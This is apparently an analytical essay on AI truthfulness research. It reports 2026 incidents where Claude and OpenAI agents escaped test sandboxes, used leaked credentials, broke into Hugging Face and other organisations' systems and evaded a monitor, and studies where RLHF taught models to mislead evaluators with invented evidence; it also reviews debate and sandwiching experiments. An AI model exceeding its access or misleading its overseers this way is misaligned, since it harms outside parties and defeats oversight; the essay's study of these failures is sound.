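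OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

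These were tests of hacking ability, not research on truthfulness. But together with other cases from the same year, they show what models did with different amounts of access:

| Where it happened | Internet access the developers or testers intended | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training and research runs, May | Controlled browsing | Used other people's Hugging Face credentials |
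| OpenAI cyber evaluations, July | None, apart from an internal service for installing software | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic cyber evaluations, from January | None, but a mistake left it open | Broke into real organisations' systems |
| Test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in August | Live internet | Took unauthorised actions online |
| OpenAI training run, September | None | Reached an outside chatbot |

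### The cost of cutting models off

The OpenAI cases support Hilton's view that mild restrictions do little once models are capable enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no browser but reached the internet through the service for installing software. OpenAI then removed more connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. It had other agents look for weaknesses, and they found a way to get limited internet access through almost every remaining connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

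Hilton had concluded that restricting models wasn't worthwhile, but OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. It paused their training after the September incident, restarted on 1 October with this restriction, and plans to keep it until better safeguards justify more access, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports.

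Both decisions may have been right when they were made. Restricting internet access for a model as weak as WebGPT would have added almost no safety, so even a small loss to the research was hard to justify. By 2026 the same restriction could prevent a break-in, which justified a much larger loss. The burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues proposed would lead to the same result.

Keeping models off the live internet may also hinder research less than Hilton expected. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents to use, and considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Stored pages would keep much of what made WebGPT useful, because its raters judged saved quotations. A model trained this way could still learn to find and cite sources, but researchers would need fresh pages to train it on questions about recent events.

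Isolating models is still difficult, and it can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the work on safeguards took substantial engineering effort and delayed the company's research. Agents that OpenAI set to test the new arrangements found ways out of their isolated machines, though OpenAI says it has since fixed these flaws. A small research group may not be able to do this much testing, but it would usually be working with weaker models.

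### How far the incidents bear on truthfulness research

A proponent can fairly say that the cyber evaluations were unusually likely to go wrong. The models were told to break into something, which nobody asks of a question-answering model, and the developers had removed safeguards on purpose. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

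OpenAI's problems began in May with fairly ordinary tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to get internet access and failed. A few days later, an agent in another training run needed a missing file. It had permission to browse, and when ordinary searches failed, it looked for the file on Hugging Face using a user's credential that was exposed online. Later in May, agents in an unrelated project used the same kind of credential to create material on the site.

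These cases are closer to WebGPT than the break-in is. A truthful model also has to look for sources, and sometimes the source it needs won't be available. Nakano and colleagues considered WebGPT safe because it could only search and read, but in 2026, agents with controlled browsing were able to change things on someone else's site. OpenAI also found that agents in one training run increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that the training reinforced this. The Wikipedia example involves much the same process.

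### Whether the stakes were low and the warnings useful

Hilton's argument for early exposure depends on the stakes being low. The harm in 2026 was small compared with the catastrophes that alignment researchers worry about, and OpenAI says that the July incident didn't affect its customers' data. But the people harmed had not agreed to take part in an experiment. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get a better score. Agents with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done more damage.

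Such failures can be rare and still do harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six harmful ones, about one in 23,500. If some of those runs had no internet access, the rate among the runs that did must be higher. A developer testing at this scale can't conclude much from a few hundred runs without incident.

Hilton also assumed that organisations would act on what they learned. Before the break-in, OpenAI mostly didn't:

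- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents get internet access they should not have had.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and removed their credentials. It restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July.
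- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI had more than six weeks from the first sightings to the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the contact between agents mattered. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

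Anthropic did no better at noticing its own incidents. It didn't discover the January incident until August, and it began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

The companies did much more afterwards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It now isolates cyber evaluations from the internet by default, and asks outside testers to check that each task can be solved and to monitor the models in real time (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

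These changes support Hilton's view that organisations learn from exposure. But they learned after the models had harmed outsiders, and what they learned didn't prevent the September incident. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

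### The period when sandboxes still work

Anthropic's cases provide the better version of the argument Hilton asked for. Its models could already do real damage, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. At least for those models in those tests, there was a period when a working sandbox would have protected people.

The period in which containment worked may have been short. The earliest of Anthropic's known incidents was in January 2026, and by late May OpenAI's agents were finding ways out of their sandboxes. The two companies had different models and different sandboxes, so the four months between these dates are only a rough guide. By September, laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). How long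 containment works also depends on the quality of the sandboxes, which developers are now improving.

There is little sign that truthfulness research caused the lapse. OpenAI says it allowed its agents some internet connections because their tasks required browsing or software packages, and Anthropic left internet access open by mistake. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents that use websites and apps, regardless of any precedent WebGPT set.

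Hilton draws the line at tasks that require real-world side effects, but that rule would not have prevented the break-ins either. The cyber evaluations only required attacks on targets inside the test, and the agents interfered with real systems in order to succeed. Researchers on a truthfulness project therefore have to make sure that the model can only read, even when its questions can be answered by reading. Stored pages now make it practical to train the model without the live web.

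## Who decides what counts as true?

People have to decide whether a model's statements meet a truthfulness standard. If they are wrong, developers will train models to repeat their mistakes. If a government or company controls them, it can use the standard for censorship. Critics have raised these worries mainly about the proposals in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). They also object that a model can mislead people without stating anything false, and that some moral and political questions have no expert answer against which to check the results of a sandwiching experiment.

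### What the standard would require

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted to judge AI systems by their statements instead of by the harm the statements cause. Proving harm requires tracing events long after a conversation ends, and people who have believed a falsehood often never find out. They also preferred a rule about truthfulness to one about honesty, partly because a system could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe whatever falsehoods are useful to it.

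Because no system can be perfectly truthful, the standard would forbid only negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that an AI system could feasibly have identified as false. The standard could become stricter as systems improve. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could require them by law.

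The rules would apply only to AI and could be stricter than those for people. Laws against lying often depend on intent to deceive, which is hard to establish for a model. But a model is cheaper to monitor than a person, and few people would defend its right to lie.

### Error and capture

*Truthful AI* concedes that nobody knows the whole truth, so any way of judging statements will make errors. It also warns that political interests could capture the judges, and that beliefs could gradually become fixed around whatever the judges first accepted. It therefore aims to rule out egregious untruths while leaving room for reasonable disagreement. It suggests using several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets.

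The paper acknowledges that having more bodies makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one. If each of five bodies had an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance of some group capturing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but the chance of all five being captured would be only 0.001%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because a government that can pressure one body can probably pressure the others.

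One reader thought this too optimistic. Many people complain that Wikipedia and academia lean left, and open-source projects and prediction markets work well mainly where claims can be tested quickly. Running a program shows whether it works, but no comparable test shows what causes a difference in outcomes between two social groups. Another reader pointed out that a 16th-century society using the same techniques would have built an AI that recommended leeches for a fever.

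A third feared that having a standard could do more harm than having none. If companies train AI systems to attract clicks, people will soon stop trusting them, because they will learn that much of the output is nonsense. People will put more trust in systems that stick to a party line if prestigious "Ministries of Truth" certify them.

Defenders of the paper answered that capture is a matter of degree and researchers can measure what share of a body's answers are inaccurate because of bias. Politics has little to do with most questions about science, mathematics or engineering, or with whether a doctor has the right specialism. Users can also ask a model whether its answer is controversial and what the best opposing argument is, although some won't ask, and the same bias may affect the reply. Standards could be optional, with competing bodies to choose from. A critic of that idea expected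 each major ideology to end up with its own AI systems, and everyone else to tolerate some propaganda they disagreed with.

In his critique *Truthfulness, standards and credibility*, Joe Collman doubts that any arrangement of institutions would solve the problem. He argues that control over what AI systems may say is very valuable and goes to the powerful by default. He regards even a good outcome as capture by a process we happen to approve of.

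He worries most about "cherished illusions", falsehoods that nearly everyone believes and can't bear to doubt. If a company's model denied one, he expects the company would give in to the outcry. It could then let the model contradict itself on the subject, but that would amount to admitting the belief is false. Otherwise it would have to adjust the model's related answers to fit, and the error would spread.

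The point that most questions are uncontroversial is a good defence of research on truthfulness, because researchers can choose questions with clear answers. It is a weaker defence of a compulsory public standard, because anyone who wanted to control the judges would care about the politically important minority of questions.

### A contested question under the standard

*Truthful AI* uses the minimum wage to show how a standard might treat questions that the evaluators can't settle. It suggests that one plausible rule is to count overconfident statements as negligent and allow any statement that is tentative enough. In the paper's example, a flat denial fails under this rule and a hedged version passes.

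| Answer to "Does a high minimum wage reduce employment?" | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No, it doesn't. | Fails | Too confident on an unsettled question |
| Yes, it destroys jobs. | Fails | Too confident in the other direction |
| It doesn't seem to reduce employment much in most places, but many people read the evidence differently. | Passes | States a view and admits the disagreement |
| It probably costs some jobs, though the evidence is mixed. | Passes | Leans the other way, equally tentatively |
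| No economist thinks it reduces employment. | Fails | Easy to check, and false |
| The minimum wage should be higher. | Unclear | A value judgement, which evidence about jobs can't settle alone |

Two models that lean in opposite directions can therefore both pass. This makes the rule much less like censorship than the critics feared, provided the evaluators agree that the question is open.

A commenter objected that people often disagree about whether a statement is controversial, because partisans may think their opponents are arguing in bad faith. If the evaluators decided that economists had settled the minimum-wage question, one of the two hedged answers might fail. The evaluators would therefore get much of their power from deciding which questions are still open.

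Hilton's proposed assistant faces a similar difficulty. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he wanted it to avoid hedging when most people would find hedging unreasonable, so how confident it should sound depends on majority opinion. He admitted it was unclear how a model should respond to controversial questions or balance truthfulness against helpfulness. He wrote that the suggestions in *Truthful AI* were not yet precise enough to turn into training objectives.

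Hedging can also mislead. *Truthful AI* assumes that a less confident statement is always less likely to be a negligent falsehood. In Collman's counterexample, a model known to be an expert on a subject says that it has no idea about a question, but that the consensus is such-and-such. A user may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the consensus. If a model is right 80% of the time when it claims "very low confidence", users will learn to read those words as meaning about 80%. Users who find the caveats tiresome may also use software that removes them.

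### Misleading with true statements

A model could persuade a user that minimum wages never cause job losses by accurately describing five real studies that found none, with suitable caveats, and leaving out the studies that found some. No single statement would be a negligent falsehood, but the user would end up with a false belief.

Collman describes several ways to do this. If a user already believes one half of a false claim, a model needs to supply only the other half. Several models could each supply a part, so that nobody could hold any of them responsible for the whole. A model could also tell a story that makes no claims about the real world but still changes how the reader sees it. He would call a system that meets the standard "credible" instead of "truthful", because the evaluators can measure only whether it avoids statements they recognise as egregiously untrue.

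Banning some methods of manipulation may do little good if others remain. Collman compares this to barring the chess program AlphaZero from giving checkmate with its queen, because an ordinary player would still lose some other way. People who hear that a system has met a truthfulness standard may also trust it more, including when it manipulates them in ways the standard doesn't cover, whereas obvious lies teach people to be careful.

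The main reply in *Truthful AI* is that users can ask follow-up questions. A user who suspects that a story influenced them can ask the model whether it told the story for that purpose. If the model falsely denies this, the standard does cover the denial. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification.

Collman thinks it is most promising when specialists use it to test a system before release, because ordinary users won't always know what to ask. He also points out that a model can't avoid misleading a particular person unless it has a good deal of information about them, but the more it has, the better it can predict which falsehoods that person won't check.

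He also objects to penalties based on how certain it is that a statement is false. *Truthful AI* suggests these because harm is hard to measure. But an obvious falsehood may do less harm than a subtle one. Few people would believe that the United States has three billion inhabitants, while many might believe 370 million.

In Collman's numerical example, a developer can halve the chance of one error only by doubling the chance of another. A large, obvious error and a small, subtle one each start with probability p and are expected to do the same harm, h, but the penalty for the large error is four times as high.

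| | Chance of large error | Chance of small error | Expected penalty | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | p | p | 4p + p = 5p | 2ph |
| Chances that minimise the penalty | p/2 | 2p | 2p + 2p = 4p | 2.5ph |

The developer reduces its expected penalty by a fifth but does 25% more harm. Collman says this exact situation is unlikely, but minimising penalties will not in general minimise harm. This mismatch would also give companies a respectable reason to reject the standard, since they could say they were trying to reduce harm directly.

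Collman's case is strongest for systems that gain something by misleading people, such as one a company has trained to make sales. He expects most advanced systems to have some such incentive. There is no reason to expect a system that misleads people only by accident to switch to subtler methods when the standard rules out falsehoods, though users may still trust it too much. Collman acknowledged that he had not made a strong case that standards would do more harm than good, only that they plausibly could, though he would bet that they would.

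He suggests showing users the worst manipulation a system can carry out and still be certified, preferably by letting them experience it where it does no damage. This would be a sensible addition to any certificate, and it would make narrow standards more useful because users would learn from comparatively weak models that a truthful statement can still mislead them.

### When experts disagree

One reader of Cotra's proposal thought sandwiching would work for medical advice but not for moral advice, on which experts might disagree with one another.

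The reader imagined a group of crowd workers who mostly oppose abortion and a group of experts who mostly support the right to it. A successful sandwiching experiment would use the crowd workers' feedback to produce a model that agreed with the experts. The crowd workers would seem to have little reason to accept that as an improvement. If researchers then applied the same method to the experts, and the resulting model favoured legalising infanticide, the experts would surely want to object, but they would be in the same position as the crowd workers they had overruled.

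Cotra didn't agree that moral advice obviously needs conceptual progress that medical advice doesn't. She expected many tasks to require similar techniques, and thought any dividing line would be whether evaluators had difficulty telling what was going on. She would start with human feedback for both kinds of advice and then try sandwiching, though she wasn't sure it would work.

Her answer covers many political questions, because disagreements about policy often depend partly on facts that are hard to evaluate. With better help, both sides could see what the evidence on minimum wages shows, even if they still disagreed about how to weigh jobs against pay. But her answer doesn't cover cases where people understand a question equally well and still disagree.

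The usual score for sandwiching can hide this problem. Imagine 100 yes-or-no moral questions and two panels of experts, A and B, who agree on 60 of them. Non-experts get help from a model, and researchers count how often their answers match each panel's:

| | Before help | After help | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with panel A | 50 | 70 | 20/50 = 40% |
| Matches with panel B | 70 | 50 | −20/30 = −67% |
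| Matches where the panels agree | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 0% |

The help moved people from one side to the other on 20 disputed questions and taught them nothing that the experts agreed on. Researchers who had consulted only panel A would still report a success. Anyone running a sandwiching experiment on such a subject should therefore report results on the undisputed questions separately.

Wentworth thought disagreements of this kind mattered little for the safety of advanced AI. He argued that most human values are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them, such as not wanting a machine to flood a room to fill a cauldron. An AI system that shared all these values but couldn't resolve the ethics of abortion would already have avoided the worst outcomes. He would even expect a reasonably good result from aligning a system with one person chosen at random. The reader replied that training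 a language model to discuss moral questions well wouldn't achieve this, and Wentworth agreed. His argument makes moral disagreement less urgent for preventing catastrophe, but a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people still has to decide how the chatbot should answer them.

### The rules that companies and governments have written

The largest developers have now published such rules. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should take an objective point of view, representing significant positions fairly and giving less attention to those with little support. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through technically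 true statements or selective emphasis, which covers, at least on paper, the manipulation that Collman said a narrow standard would miss.

These documents partly provide the criteria Hilton lacked, and developers use them in training. But the company still decides which questions are contested and which the evidence has settled.

Developers have also begun to test for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of bias. A month later, Anthropic published a test that compares the quality of a model's responses to the same request made from opposing political sides, such as a request for an essay defending each party's health policy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main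 grader, but released the test so that others could repeat it.

Even-handedness is easier to measure than truth because nobody has to decide which side is right. But a model that wrote two equally inaccurate essays could get a perfect score, and one that accurately reported stronger evidence for one side might lose points.

The American government has gone further by making truthfulness a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for these models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the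 user asks for them or can readily see them.

The truth-seeking principle is close to the proposal in *Truthful AI*, including its allowance for hedging. The neutrality principle shows why critics worried about capture. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and names no dogma from the political right. Its supporters can point to real falsehoods, such as AI-generated images that changed the race of America's founders. But a later president could keep the principle and change the example to a different ideology.

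The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies mostly on contracts and disclosure. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, obtain documents explaining how a model works and what it is for, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. The agency that bought the model judges whether it complies, since no independent body rules on disputed answers. The order applies only to government purchases, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to satisfy its largest customers.

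## Can people judge answers they could not have produced?

People who rate a model's answers may be unable to tell which ones are true, even when everyone agrees on what would make an answer true. Wentworth feared that training on their ratings would produce answers that look good to them without being good. He therefore called any project that judges its success entirely by human feedback "completely and totally doomed", even if its demonstrations were impressive.

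More careful raters would not necessarily do better. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator. They don't know enough to ask the most important question, which is whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, so they could study the plans for weeks and approve them without raising it.

### The business owner and the lawyer

Wentworth argued that people have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good solution. When a lawyer drafts a contract for a business owner, the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, and the owner has a rough idea of that but doesn't know the law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than the two could write together. In a sandwiching experiment, the ordinary owner corresponds to the less expert group, the lawyer to the model, and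 the owner with legal training to the experts. Wentworth had seen the same thing in technology companies, where product designers who could write code got far better results than those who had to tell an engineer what they wanted.

Shah suggested giving the owner more time. An owner who studied the relevant law for a year might write as good a contract as the expert. A year is too long to spend on a single contract, but Shah hoped that iterated amplification could provide something similar, because copies of an AI system that imitates a person could share the work. Wentworth pointed out that this provides more people, none of whom thinks for long. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely, and said he hoped that an enormous team of copies of the owner could draft as good a contract as an expert.

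Cotra explained the idea with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and the buyer cares about 12 things, such as safety and price. If each check takes an hour, one person would need 72,000 hours, or about 36 working years. With 72,000 copies of the buyer, all the checks would take an hour. Another 6,000 copies could spend an hour combining the reports on each neighbourhood. A knockout tournament among the neighbourhoods would then take 13 rounds of an hour each, so the buyer would have an answer in 15 hours.

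The work of looking for a house is easy to divide among copies of a model, because one copy can find out the crime rate without knowing the price. Reviewing a contract is harder to divide, because one clause may change the effect of another 40 pages later, and copies that each read only one of the two clauses would miss this.

Wentworth saw no reason to expect that a hierarchy of people who each think briefly would achieve what one person could by thinking for a long time. He compared it to an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. One reader replied that the person in charge at each level could weigh the reports and decide for themselves. Another replied that the hierarchy could spend more than 99% of its time checking its own work. Christiano, who devised the scheme, said that it would be like a person thinking for a long time if all went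 well, but that nobody knew whether it would.

Sandwiching rules out expert help, so the owner can't ask a trusted legal expert which drafts are good. The idea behind debate is roughly that the owner could instead hire a second lawyer, no more trustworthy than the first, to attack the first one's draft.

### Training that raises approval

Wentworth's prediction about ratings has held up in a direct test. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with human feedback in the usual way and compared people's judgements of their answers before and after. They used two tasks for which they already had the right answers:

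- **Questions about stories.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them.
- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a short program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

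The experiment with stories used two reward models. One was trained on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on chatbot users' general ratings. People approved of the language models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
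|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With specific ratings, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They accepted 41% of wrong answers before the models received this training and 65% afterwards. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

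Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The evaluators had only three minutes to judge a long story, and more time would surely have helped. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests, to imitate what a hurried evaluator checks. This was a fair imitation, since the test results matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another. The experiment used lack of time as a stand-in for lack of knowledge. A developer can fix a lack of time by paying raters to work more slowly, but that won't help raters who don't understand the subject.

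### Letting people question the model

The evaluators in that experiment could not ask the model anything. In the first trial of sandwiching, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had earlier let people question a chatbot however they liked. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge in many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, with five minutes per question. Each group had five members, who answered 100 questions with the chatbot and another 100 without it.

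| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, voting together | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the chatbot closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. They also beat the model by about 10 points, so they can't simply have copied its answers. They had learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers were consistent. Those working on the stories asked for quotations and looked them up.

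But the participants also became overconfident. Even on the exam questions where confidence in the group's combined vote was highest, at 99%, the vote was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them, which is the failure Wentworth described.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight. The researchers left out one member of each group who did far better alone than the model did, because participants had to know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, giving them expert data they were supposed to manage without. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy with the chatbot rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Still, people overseeing a model that knows more than any expert would have no answer key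 to check whether their questioning was working.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Two early studies found that short debates between people didn't help judges answer hard questions about stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters.

Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and chose when to end the debate. The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

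Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Without help, they could do little better than guess. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges must have relied mostly on the arguments.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did the same.

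The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled arguers would help judges in debates but mislead them more in consultancies with a dishonest expert. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well, a mistake that a more skilled debater would make less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest expert, and a more skilled liar would hide it better.

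Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. The 21 human judges had passed a trial stage, and they gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

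| Experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, made more persuasive (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In a larger experiment with AI judges, training debaters to be more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts, because their arguments for right answers improved more than their arguments for wrong ones. The same training led to less accurate verdicts when the model was a consultant, arguing without an opponent.

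People who had read the stories scored 89% in earlier research, which would mean that debate closed 97% of the gap between judges who had not read them and people who had. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that all careful readers had answered correctly, so readers might have scored higher than 89% on those questions. If readers would have scored 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap, which is still a good result.

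The judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An overseer could accept these verdicts and send the rest for further checking. Surprisingly, judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

The judges' success depended largely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Outside fiction, evidence this reliable is harder to provide because the source itself may be wrong, as with WebGPT's references. The judges also lacked only information, and could understand the right passage as well as the debaters did once they had seen it. But someone who doesn't understand statistics may learn nothing from seeing the right table.

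### When the judge has the same information

Debates about a story hidden from the judge don't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) examined this by running debates on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and TruthfulQA. They used language models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters.

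Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. When no text was hidden from the judges, those weaker than the debaters did about as well, or only slightly worse, by answering the questions on their own. When there was a hidden text, debate helped, though less than letting the judge read the text. The researchers admit that they had hoped for more and that consultancy is probably easy to beat.

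It is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real model would usually argue for the answer it thinks right. Let a be the chance that a judge accepts a right answer from the adviser, b the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one, and q the share of questions on which the adviser is right. When there are two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is

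q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

In consultancy, the adviser is assigned the correct answer half the time. A judge who accepts 90% of the adviser's recommendations, whether right or wrong, is therefore right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If the adviser instead chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, the same judge is right 82% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose, and found that judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. When they added an opponent, judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. With made-up numbers, suppose that an opponent reduces acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85% and of wrong answers from 90% to 60%:

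| How often the adviser is right | Judge's accuracy with the adviser alone | Judge's accuracy with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 80.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 67% |

Someone who only wants an answer from a model that is usually right does slightly better without an opponent. But training the model requires judges to approve right answers more often than wrong ones. Without an opponent, they approve both 90% of the time, so their ratings give the model no incentive to be right. With an opponent, they approve right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Debate can therefore be useful in training even when it doesn't improve the judges' overall accuracy.

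*Confirmation bias* (2025) highlights a stronger comparison from earlier work, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. If judges do almost as well this way as in a full debate, most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides, and developers could leave out the rebuttals.

The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge gives better reward labels to a stronger model's answers after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer, and reports that debate helps. This setup is closer to how a developer would use debate in training than a test of whether the judge can pick the right answer.

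### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the story debates had no reason to prefer either answer, but people often already have opinions about real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19 after recording their existing beliefs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
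| Judges with mainstream beliefs, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |

A single adviser left people slightly worse informed. It did the most harm when it disagreed with judges who held mainstream beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% as the adviser talked them out of some correct beliefs. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, which is useful but much less than in the story experiments, and judges were still wrong on three claims in ten.

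*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measured what judges believed beforehand. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.61% after a debate, while those who heard a single expert fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Judges who were highly confident after the debate gave more reliable verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had also found.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The judges in the debates started about 10 points below those in the consultancies, so they had more room to improve by luck. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but its significance test gave a p-value of 1.0, so a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance.

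Many debate experiments, including those of Kenton and colleagues, used AI judges because they are cheap. If people can correct their beliefs after a debate and weak models can't, these experiments may make debate look less useful for people than it is. Weak AI judges might still give better labels after a debate than after consultancy, because a consultant can make their judgments worse while a debate leaves them unchanged.

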